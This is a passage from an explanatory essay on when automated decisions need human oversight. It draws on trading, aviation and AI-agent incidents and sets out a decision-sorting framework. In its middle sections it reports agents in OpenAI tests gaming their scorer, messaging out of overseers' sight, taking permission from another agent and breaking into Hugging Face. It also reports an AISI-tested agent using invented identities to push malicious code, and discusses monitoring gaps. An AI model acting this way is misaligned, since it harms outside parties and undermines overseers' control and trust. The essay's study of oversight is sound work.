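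Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They examined the exchange's trading records and found that these traders had behaved as they had on the three days before, trading a great deal and holding little. In an early presentation of the study, they cited and disagreed with a June 2010 survey in which more than 80% of American retail investment advisers named high-frequency trading, along with overreliance on computers, as the main contributor to the day's volatility.

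High-frequency trading may still have made the fall worse. Selling quickly does little harm on a normal day, when buyers are waiting, but may deepen a fall when they have gone. It is also hard to blame the fund's sale alone. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. The program seems to have done much more harm when few people were willing to buy. Its designers could have allowed for this by making it slow down when the price dropped.

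A trader could not have understood the crash in time to act on it. Even trained investigators with access to the records took nearly five months to reach their main findings. The agencies issued preliminary findings on 18 May and the main ones on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In July 2012 it was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

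All eight servers still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On the seven updated servers, an order with this setting started the new software, but on the eighth it started Power Peg. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not retested the function, which could no longer detect when to stop.

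In the 45 minutes after trading opened at 9:30 on 1 August, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It eventually lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million for every minute of the fault. Its trades also moved market prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

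The staff could have found the fault before any of this happened. From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the order servers and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and the employees generally didn't read them. Anyone who did might well have been puzzled by the name of a function that the company had abandoned nine years earlier, but would have had up to 89 minutes to ask a colleague about it.

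When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these were coming from. Their monitoring tool gave no alarms, didn't show each account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed that limit within the first second.

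The people on the loop recognised early that something was wrong and tried to find the fault while the servers continued to trade. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing the latest change is a common and often sensible response to a fault, but here the new software had kept Power Peg from starting, so removing it spread the fault from one server to all eight.

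Knight's staff could have disconnected all the servers without knowing which one was faulty. This would have interrupted customers' orders and presumably cost the company some business, but probably far less than $10 million a minute. But Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system, so they had to weigh that choice for the first time during the emergency.

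Knight also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013) and neither admitted nor denied the findings. This account is therefore the regulator's, although the company accepted it for the purposes of the settlement.

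### The Überlingen collision, 1 July 2002

Ten years before Knight's loss, a person intervened in a midair emergency and added to the danger. A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, advises one crew to climb and the other to descend.

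Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). TCAS first warned the Boeing's crew about other traffic at 21:34:42. Fourteen seconds later it advised them to descend, and about two seconds after that they switched off the autopilot and began descending.

Meanwhile the controller had noticed that the aircraft were too close and had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. An early account, AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), gives his words as "descend Flight Level 350, expedite, I have crossing traffic". The crew had started to descend when TCAS advised them to climb.

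They noticed the contradiction. On the cockpit recording, one of them remarked that the system said "climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They continued to descend, and the controller repeated his instruction. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS advised them to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

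Either source of advice alone might have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. Without TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at its height while the Tupolev passed below it, although the BFU found that the controller had acted too late to guarantee the required distance. Both aircraft descended because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

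The people involved each lacked something they needed. Crews report TCAS manoeuvres to the controller by radio, and the Boeing's crew did this at 21:35:19, only 13 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew knew about both instructions but had no clear rule about which to follow. The BFU found that the international rules, the airlines' procedures and the manufacturer's instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* points out that the night was clear and the crews saw each other's aircraft, but the aircraft still collided.

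The controller also could not oversee the traffic properly. He was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had tolerated at night for years. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilot's website Code7700, adds that he was covering two screens without working telephones and didn't know that some of his warning systems were switched off. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

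The collision shows that a person can make things worse by stepping in during the last minute, when an automatic system is already acting on information the person doesn't have. It doesn't show that controllers are useless, because a second controller at the other screen might have noticed the conflict several minutes earlier, when there was still time for a calm instruction, and TCAS might never have had to give any advice.

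The Boeing's copilot had handed over the controls 12 seconds before the first warning to go to the lavatory, so the captain was flying alone. He still began to follow TCAS within about two seconds, because he didn't compare its advice with anyone else's. The Tupolev had more people in the cockpit, but they had to choose between two instructions with 36 seconds left before the collision.

The BFU concluded in its investigation report that once TCAS has given such advice, the only sensible procedure is to follow it immediately and tell the controller afterwards. If a crew checks with the controller first, it may have too little time left to avoid the other aircraft. A crew that always follows TCAS cannot reject a mistaken advisory. But each aircraft's advice depends on the other crew following theirs, so if one crew makes an exception, the other crew's advice becomes dangerous. According to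 Code7700, international rules now also put TCAS above the controller. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre, but the rules have already settled which instruction to follow.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents in isolated environments and switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, many of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

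OpenAI allowed three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. The researchers reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents had set up a message board that OpenAI never intended to exist. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

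Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and this led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI's count also suggests that the impossible tasks mattered a great deal. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

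The agents also influenced one another's decisions about what was allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after noting in its reasoning that an action would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. The exchange resembled a human approval step, though no person was involved. Some agents refused to take part, but their refusals didn't stop the others.

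OpenAI reports in its technical account that the attacking agents went from initial access to one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. But by then, people at OpenAI had had signs of trouble for more than six weeks.

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to one of the hacking tests, where they again found agents passing messages. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a software service they all shared. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, took it offline and closed the weakness they had found. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by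 the next day the agents had a new message board.

Other employees had seen agents communicating, but the leaders of the July response didn't know this had happened or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these communications as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In a sense, OpenAI's staff together knew enough to stop the agents before the attack, but no one knew all of it.

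Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another alarm at OpenAI pointed to unusual activity on its internal accounts. While investigating, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible when staff learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of these credentials after the break-in. This happened on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

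By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, and OpenAI's staff had not ended it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Activity on the message board dropped sharply late the next day. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

OpenAI needed several more days to stop everything. On 19 and 20 July it halted the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut off much of the research environment's outside access. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the model family at the centre of the incident, but on 29 July it reported finding and shutting down one more version. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. AI Village had a harmless version of this problem when its agents' stored notes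 kept a false claim in circulation after people had corrected it.

Even with hindsight, people had trouble following what the agents had done. Reading all 70,000 messages at one every ten seconds would take a person about 194 hours. Wijk and colleagues had around 1,300 long records of individual agents' work and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the evaluated records, agents had falsified some of what the record showed, though only on a small scale. But people could have prevented the attack without reading every message, by noticing that the board existed and stopping the test until someone understood why it was there.

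OpenAI has programs that monitor its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Staff also may not act on an alert. On 27 June they received one and let the test continue. OpenAI has since told its responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, so they no longer need to prove that something is wrong before stopping it.

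The account of what staff knew and when comes from OpenAI itself, because Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, mainly between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI's response was outside their remit. The test was also unusual. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT. The incident is therefore better evidence of how slowly people can recognise a failure than of how often agents in ordinary use will cause one.

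### A harmful change that a maintainer rejected

A few days later, agents in another test tried to cause harm outside the test, and a person stopped the most serious attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a hacking exercise with internet access on and some of the models' safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise in 10 of its 122 runs. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions.

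The most serious attempt targeted an open-source project, to which one agent tried to add malicious code. The agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that the agents' actions harmed anyone.

The maintainer was in a much better position than the people in the other cases. The code could not become part of the project without approval, so waiting was safe and nobody had to undo anything. The maintainer also had the authority to reject the code and, unlike a user who wants an agent to finish a job, had no stake in the agent's task.

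AISI's staff were slower to notice the problem but quick to stop it. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic on 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They had clearer evidence than OpenAI's staff had on 27 June, since they soon found an attempt to harm an outside project. But they also stopped the runs before investigating the details, which Knight's staff failed to do.

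One refusal does not show that human approval reliably stops such attempts. AISI warns that in several cases the outcome rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A more convincing false identity or a more tired maintainer might have changed the result. The agents also took some actions that needed no approval, such as leaving accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

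The table compares how long people had with how long they took. Both times start at the first sign that somebody could have acted on. For Überlingen, this is when TCAS advised the Boeing's crew to descend.

| Case | Time until serious harm or an automatic stop | Time people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash (futures) | About 4½ minutes from the start of the steep fall to the automatic pause | Longer than 4½ minutes; the exchange's program acted first |
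| Knight Capital | 89 minutes from the first e-mail to the market's opening | About 134 minutes to stop the orders |
| Überlingen | 36 seconds | About 2 seconds for the Boeing's crew to follow TCAS; the Tupolev's crew did not resolve the contradiction in time |
| Hugging Face | More than six weeks from the first observation in late May to the attack | About eight weeks to recognise what was happening |
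| Code change in AISI's test | No deadline, because the change had to wait for approval | The maintainer refused before it could take effect |

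## Sorting decisions into those that can run alone and those that need oversight

Knight's staff had to decide during an emergency whether to disconnect their servers. An organisation can settle many such questions beforehand by sorting the decisions it automates. It should sort types of decision, not whole programs, because one AI agent may look up an order, refund it and e-mail the customer, and these actions can do very different amounts of harm.

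Each type can go into one of five groups:

- **Run alone:** nobody reviews it routinely.
- **Watch in aggregate:** people review totals, samples and error rates.
- **Approve individually:** each case waits for a person.
- **Limit automatically:** the program acts within fixed limits and stops when it reaches one.
- **Do not automate:** people decide, perhaps with information from a program.

Some types of decision belong in two groups. For example, ordinary cases may have automatic limits, while those above a certain amount need approval. People sort decisions by first judging each one by itself, then looking at what it is connected to. The second step can only add oversight, because having no connections doesn't make a harmful decision harmless.

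### Scoring a decision by itself

Whether a program can make a decision alone depends on how much harm a wrong decision does, whether anyone can reverse it, how soon the error shows, and how new the situation is to the program.

The size of the harm and the time until someone notices it should be considered together, because small losses add up over time. Suppose the online shop's photo tagger gets 100 tags wrong each day, each wrong tag loses five cents in sales, and someone notices after 30 days. The loss is 100 × $0.05 × 30 = $150. Another program sorts customers' e-mails and puts ten a day in the wrong folder, each of which loses the shop $20 in sales. Staff never see these e-mails, so the problem goes unnoticed for 60 days. The loss is 10 × $20 × 60 = $12,000, which is 80 times the tagger's, although the e-mail program makes only a tenth as many errors a day.

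Whether an action can be reversed depends on its effects outside the software as well as on whether the software has an undo button. The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, points out that a change can be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an e-mail it has sent to a customer.

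Novelty mainly affects how far to trust the other scores. A program that has handled a million ordinary returns has a known error rate for them, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it will err on a new product line or a new kind of fraud. IMDA also expects more errors from agents that choose their own steps than from agents that follow a set procedure.

The score for harm and reversibility should set the minimum level of oversight, and slow detection or novelty can raise it. The four scores should not be averaged, because quick detection and familiarity could then offset harm that is hard to undo. For example, a payment to the wrong person may show up within an hour, and the program may have made thousands of similar payments before, but neither of these recovers the money.

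Dayos, which sells business automation software, sorted requests this way when it replaced its own IT help desk system with an agent. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, the agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

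The case study gives no error rates, so it shows that a company can work this way but not that Dayos drew the lines in the right places. Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If a login goes to an intruder, someone can cancel it but can't undo what the intruder read in the meantime. The question about whether review is realistic also needs care, because being unable to review a harmful decision in time is a reason to set limits or keep the decision with people, and never justifies letting it run alone.

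### Mapping the connections

Suppose the shop also has a program that orders stock and one that freezes accounts suspected of fraud. Independent sellers also use the shop's website, so some of those accounts provide people's livelihoods. The shop now has five programs, and their connections can take six forms.

| Connection | What to ask | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Which programs read the same data? | Pricing and stock ordering both read the stock count |
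| Shared model or update | Which programs would change on the same night? | Photo tagging and e-mail sorting run on one supplier's model |
| Outputs that feed other programs | Who reads the result, inside or outside the company? | Competitors' programs read the shop's prices |
| Shared money or capacity | What could several programs use up together? | Stock orders and refunds draw on the same bank account |
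| Shared permissions | What could a program do with its login beyond its own task? | The pricing program's login can also change suppliers' bank details |
| Speed | How many steps can happen before somebody looks? | Pricing takes 24 steps a day, and an analyst looks once |

Permissions are easy to overlook because they connect programs that exchange no data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. A user asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall's logs. The agent deletes the logs because its login allows this, although the user had no authority over them. Any program that uses those logs to detect intruders can no longer read them.

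To draw the map, people can use a method that Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) developed for teams of people and machines in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They draw an arrow from each action to whoever observes its result. They then list the ways each arrow could fail, such as a wrong, late or constantly changing output, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. The paper demonstrates the method on an invented airport scheduling system, so it has no track record in a company like the shop, but the method does not require a person at either end of an arrow.

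The tracing can also show whether a link amplifies or dampens an error. Suppose the pricing program raises a price when fewer than 50 items are left. If errors make the stock count waver between 49 and 51, the price jumps up and down all day, and competitors' programs respond to every jump. If the program instead raises the price below 45 items and lowers it again only above 55, the same wavering count doesn't change the price.

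It helps to mark who controls the far end of each arrow. Reid and colleagues propose their distinction between a company's own system, a shared platform and the open internet for this kind of triage, because it determines who can fix a problem. The shop, for example, can rewrite its ordering program but can only guess what the competitor's program will do with its prices.

### Finding connections that nobody drew

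A map contains only the connections that somebody knew about. Three tests can find others.

Ordinary logs rarely show which error caused which, but engineers can test this in a *joint simulation* on past data. They plant a mistake, such as a stock count of 4 instead of 40, and compare the result with a run without it. If 50 planted mistakes directly cause 35 further wrong actions, R is about 0.7. Language models can act differently on identical instructions, so engineers need several runs of each version to separate the effect of the mistake from chance. The estimate covers only the programs in the simulation.

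Engineers can also switch one program off and see what else changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents with and without other agents present, and "chaos testing", in which engineers deliberately disrupt parts of a system. If stock orders change by 15% on days when the pricing program is off, and normally vary by 3%, the two are connected even if no arrow joins them on the map. It is safer to try this on a copy of the system first. Testing during a quiet hour can give false reassurance, because some connections appear only under load, as with the 400 programs that overwhelmed a server with repeated requests.

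The third test is to *check whether errors coincide*. Two programs that each get 1% of the same 10,000 products wrong should share only about one error if they are independent. If they share 30, the correlation between their errors is

(0.003 − 0.01²) / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.29.

Even a correlation of 0.1 made the total loss vary about thirty times as much as it would with independent errors. The test shows where to look for the cause, which might be a shared supplier or a faulty product list, but doesn't identify it. The test requires correct answers, so somebody has to check a sample of products by hand. For programs that do different work, such as tagging and e-mail sorting, the shop can compare daily error rates to see whether they rise on the same days.

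### When it pays to review a stream of decisions

For a large stream of similar decisions, a calculation can show whether individual review is worth its cost. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong and L the loss from each wrong one. The reviewer catches a share c of the wrong decisions, but also overturns a share f of the right ones, and each of those mistakes costs M. Review pays when

c·p·L − f·(1 − p)·M > review cost + delay cost.

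The left side is the average gain from reviewing one decision. The decision is wrong with probability p, in which case the reviewer saves L with probability c. It is right with probability 1 − p, in which case the reviewer loses M with probability f. These numbers should all come from the same stream of decisions, because a catch rate from one kind of work may not hold in another.

Suppose p is 1%, L is $100, c is 60% and f is zero. The gain from review is 0.6 × 0.01 × $100 = $0.60 per decision. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour and takes three minutes per decision, each review costs $2, which is $1.40 more than the gain.

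If each wrong decision directly causes 0.9 further wrong ones on average, each also costing $100, the expected loss from one original error rises tenfold, to $1,000, and the gain from review rises to $6.00. If reviewers mistakenly overturn 2% of right decisions at $50 each, these mistakes cost 0.02 × 0.99 × $50 = $0.99 per decision.

| Case | Gain per decision | After the $2 review cost |
|---|---|---|
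| No further errors, f = 0 | $0.60 | −$1.40 |
| R = 0.9, f = 0 | $6.00 | +$4.00 |
| No further errors, f = 2%, M = $50 | −$0.39 | −$2.39 |
| R = 0.9, f = 2%, M = $50 | $5.01 | +$3.01 |

In the third case, review would do harm even if it cost nothing. There are 99 right decisions for every wrong one, so even a reviewer who rarely overturns a right decision can do more harm than she prevents. Review becomes worthwhile when R passes 0.7 if she never overturns a right decision, or when it reaches about 0.8 if she overturns 2% of them.

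The $6.00 assumes that the reviewer stops the chain at its start. If she corrects a wrong price the next day but leaves the mistaken orders it caused, she saves at most the first $100, and the gain falls back to $0.60. Delay can also cancel the benefit. If holding each decision until a person is free costs $4 in lost business, the case with R = 0.9 and f = 0 only breaks even.

One reported case suggests that human review can cost more than the program it oversees. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer service agent, while the language model's usage fees made up 20 to 25%. The evidence is secondhand, and Pan's company sells to businesses that build such systems.

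### Where the calculation fails

Deciding whether a program can run alone requires an error rate, and nobody has one for a new program. A program that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 300 decisions without an error, so a run of that length rules out a 1% error rate with only about 95% confidence. If an error costs $1 million, even a rate of one in 100,000 adds $10 to the expected cost of every decision, and ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 300,000 decisions without an error. Until then, it is safer to assume the highest error rate that the evidence allows.

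Averages also mislead when one loss could ruin the company. Suppose each decision has a one in 100 million chance of causing a $100 million loss that would bankrupt it. The expected loss is $1 per decision, so a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves an average of 60 cents, and the $2 review fails the cost test. But if the company makes a million such decisions a year, it has about a 1% chance of going bankrupt each year. Its owners might reasonably pay far more than the average loss to avoid that, so they should handle decisions that could ruin the company separately from the cost test.

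Some interests should not be traded against review costs. If a benefits agency applied the test to wrongful refusals, it would find that review is worth its cost for a $4,000 claim but not for a $40 claim. The person claiming $40 may need the money more, and has the same right to a correct decision. Once the agency has accepted that it must review, the test can still help it choose between two ways of doing so.

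A company can also easily understate L, because it pays for the review while someone else may bear the loss. IMDA mentions that different companies' pricing agents could watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. The shop would profit from this, so the problem would never show up in a calculation of its own losses.

When R is 1 or more, the expected loss is infinite, so any review with a catch rate above zero passes the test, whatever it costs. The test therefore can't help the shop choose between reviews, and a review has to be judged by whether it brings R below 1. Reviewers who catch 60% of wrong actions reduce an R of 2 to 0.8, provided they examine every action before it causes the next. People can't do this if the programs act every second, so the shop then needs automatic limits.

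### Sorting the shop's programs

With scores, a map and the cost test, the shop can now sort its five programs.

| Program | By itself | Connections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo tagging | Cheap, reversible errors | None that matter while only shoppers read the tags | Run alone |
| E-mail sorting | Small errors that stay hidden | Shares a model with photo tagging | Watch in aggregate, with a weekly sample of every folder |
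| Pricing | Small changes, quick to correct | Strong links to competitors and to stock ordering | Limit automatically and watch in aggregate |
| Stock ordering | Moderate to large sums, hard to reverse after delivery | Reads sales and stock counts, spends shared money | Limit automatically; approve large orders individually |
| Account freezing | Can stop a seller's income | Almost none | Approve individually |
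| Closing an account for good and keeping its balance | Severe and hard to reverse | Almost none | Do not automate |

Account freezing shows why the map cannot replace the first score. No other program reads a freeze, so R is close to zero, and on the map the program looks as harmless as the photo tagger. But suppose 10% of the freezes it proposes are wrong, and each wrong freeze costs an innocent seller $1,500. A reviewer who catches 60% of them saves 0.6 × 0.1 × $1,500 = $90 per case. If she also rejects 5% of the justified freezes, and each rejection lets a thief take another $400, the loss is 0.05 × 0.9 × $400 = $18 per case. The net gain is $72, which easily covers half an hour of her time at $20. Because a thief can empty an account while the case waits, the shop can let the program hold payments for two hours by itself, which is easy to reverse, and leave the freeze to the reviewer.

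In pricing, by contrast, changes that each look sensible can add up to a large one. Suppose a shop's program always sets its price 1% below a competitor's, the competitor's program does the same to the shop, and both act once an hour. After each full round, the shop's price is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 times what it was. A $100 coat would cost about $62 after 24 hours, but a reviewer who approved the changes one by one would see 24 sensible cuts of just under 2% each.

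Reviewing them would also fail the cost test. If a wrong price loses $3 and R is 0.9, the expected loss is $30 for each original error, and with the earlier 1% error rate and 60% catch rate, review gains only $0.18 per decision. A rule that stops the program when a price has dropped by 10% in a day would end this exchange in the sixth hour, because it is based on the total change rather than the latest step.

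Stock ordering needs both a spending limit and human review of large orders. Errors elsewhere can lead to bad orders. If the price of a coat drops too far, sales rise, and the ordering program responds to the extra sales as if demand had risen and buys more coats. IMDA describes a similar cascade, in which an agent makes up an inventory figure and later steps order far too much or too little. A weekly limit caps total spending, while requiring approval for orders above, say, $10,000 gives someone a chance to question a sudden order for 3,000 coats. Deciding how to choose other individual cases for review is part of designing the review itself.

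### Should the edges of a network come first?

An organisation that can't calculate all this might prefer a simple rule based on who interacts with whom. Mckernon and Shovelain propose one in *Keep humans in the loop*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis. They represent people as points in a network and interactions between two people as lines. They would rather automate a point with few connections at the edge of the network than a well-connected point whose removal would split the network (a *cut vertex*).

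Their reason concerns empathy rather than how errors spread. They argue that people who deal with one another feel some empathy, and that this limits "races to the bottom", in which everyone follows their own incentives and all end up worse off. On this view, automating a job that connects two groups removes much more empathy than automating solitary data entry. They call this a hypothesis and support it with examples, such as self-service checkouts that make shopping harder for some disabled people. The flash crash is a partial counterexample, because people at trading firms made it worse by withdrawing one by one.

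It is tempting to apply the rule to programs, since a mistake in a well-connected program can reach more places. As a way of sorting decisions it fails in three situations:

- Account freezing sits at the edge of the shop's network, so the rule would automate it early, although it is one of the last decisions that should run without a person.
- A program that reads from twelve others to print a weekly sales chart has twelve connections, but if no other program reads the chart, it spreads nothing. What counts is the arrows that lead out.
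- A scanner that counts stock has one connection, which leads to the ordering program. If nine in ten of its wrong counts cause a wrong order, its R is 0.9. A program that feeds twenty others, each of which acts on 2% of its errors, has an R of only 0.4.

Putting a person at the connecting point can also fail, because more decisions arrive there than anywhere else. The controller at Überlingen was the only link between two crews and two screens, and he was overloaded.

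Cut vertices are still useful for deciding where to put a safeguard. In the shop, every wrong stock count must pass through the ordering program before it becomes a payment to a supplier, so one spending limit there protects against errors from every scanner and sales report that feeds the program. Mckernon and Shovelain also recommend that when an organisation automates a connecting point, people on either side should still be able to reach each other, as when a customer at a self-service till can find a member of staff. Under this recommendation, a seller with a frozen account would be able to contact a person.

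### How official guidance sorts AI agents

Governments have begun to publish their own methods for sorting decisions, and the main ones for AI agents differ in how much they leave to the organisation's judgement.

IMDA lists factors that affect the severity and likelihood of harm, and recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. Users can add their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. Because IMDA does not set fixed tiers, companies have to define their own. Dayos uses three tiers, while the pharmaceutical company MSD uses five levels based on how independently an agent acts.

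The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, 2025), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines for all kinds of AI in finance that rated each use by impact, complexity and reliance. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, explains reliance as how much autonomy the system has and how much human oversight it gets. MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic rules are enough for drafting e-mails or summarising internal meetings, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, and that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 about further guidance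 on agents.

A separate MAS paper proposes SAFR, a framework for checking an agent's individual actions before it takes them. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals among the actions covered, some of which would trigger human review. SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

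The cyber security agencies of the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance give the strictest advice, which is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They still describe how to approve riskier actions, perhaps because an agent given a harmless task can end up doing something harmful. They say that people, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval.

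| | IMDA | MAS | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the level | Severity and likelihood, including reversibility, autonomy and system complexity | Consequences of poor performance and autonomy, among other factors | Impact, likelihood and reversibility |
| Low | The organisation decides | Basic rules of use | The agent may act |
| Moderate | Approval at checkpoints that the organisation chooses | Controls in proportion to the risk | Several agents must approve |
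| High | A person approves | Stricter scrutiny and controls | Several agents and a person must approve |
| Status | Recommended practice | Supervisory expectations from October 2027 | Advice |

The Five Eyes' moderate tier depends on the approving agents making different mistakes, so an organisation that relies on it should test whether they make the same ones.

Connections between systems play only a small part in these tiers. IMDA comes closest to assessing them, because it counts how many business processes an agent supports and how important they are, and its May 2026 version added system complexity as a risk factor. But complexity is a poor measure of coupling, since the two booksellers' programs were coupled even though each did only one multiplication. ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, similarly objected to MAS's proposal, arguing that risk comes from how a firm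 uses AI, how far it relies on it and what the impact could be, not from the model's complexity alone. Its members would bear the cost of stricter ratings, but the argument is sound, though incomplete. ASIFMA's approach would still rate each firm's use separately, so a hundred banks could each correctly rate the same small program as low-risk without anyone considering what happens if all hundred fail together.

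### When a program stops being low-stakes and independent

A program sorted as low-stakes and independent may not stay that way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented scenario in which each step is plausible. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, contracts and e-mail so that it can handle purchasing, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output, though nobody decided that it should become so important. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and can change contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal.

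The number of possible interactions also supports the objection. Ten programs form 45 pairs that might affect each other, while a hundred form 4,950. A company that steadily adds programs will soon be unable to test every pair.

The best answer is to make new connections visible by default. If somebody has to register a link before one program can read another's output, registering it prompts people to sort the decisions again. MSD has a similar rule. According to IMDA, agents from outside suppliers have to stay within their supplier's software unless the company decides otherwise. Registration doesn't work for outputs that anyone can see, such as prices on a website, so the shop should treat those as connected from the start.

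Other changes should also send a decision back for sorting:

- The program gets a new tool, data source or permission, or starts to handle a new kind of case.
- Its supplier updates the model, or a second program in the company moves to the same model.
- It makes twice as many decisions as when someone last sorted it, since the damage before anyone notices grows in proportion.
- Its error rate, or the rate at which people override it, leaves the usual range.
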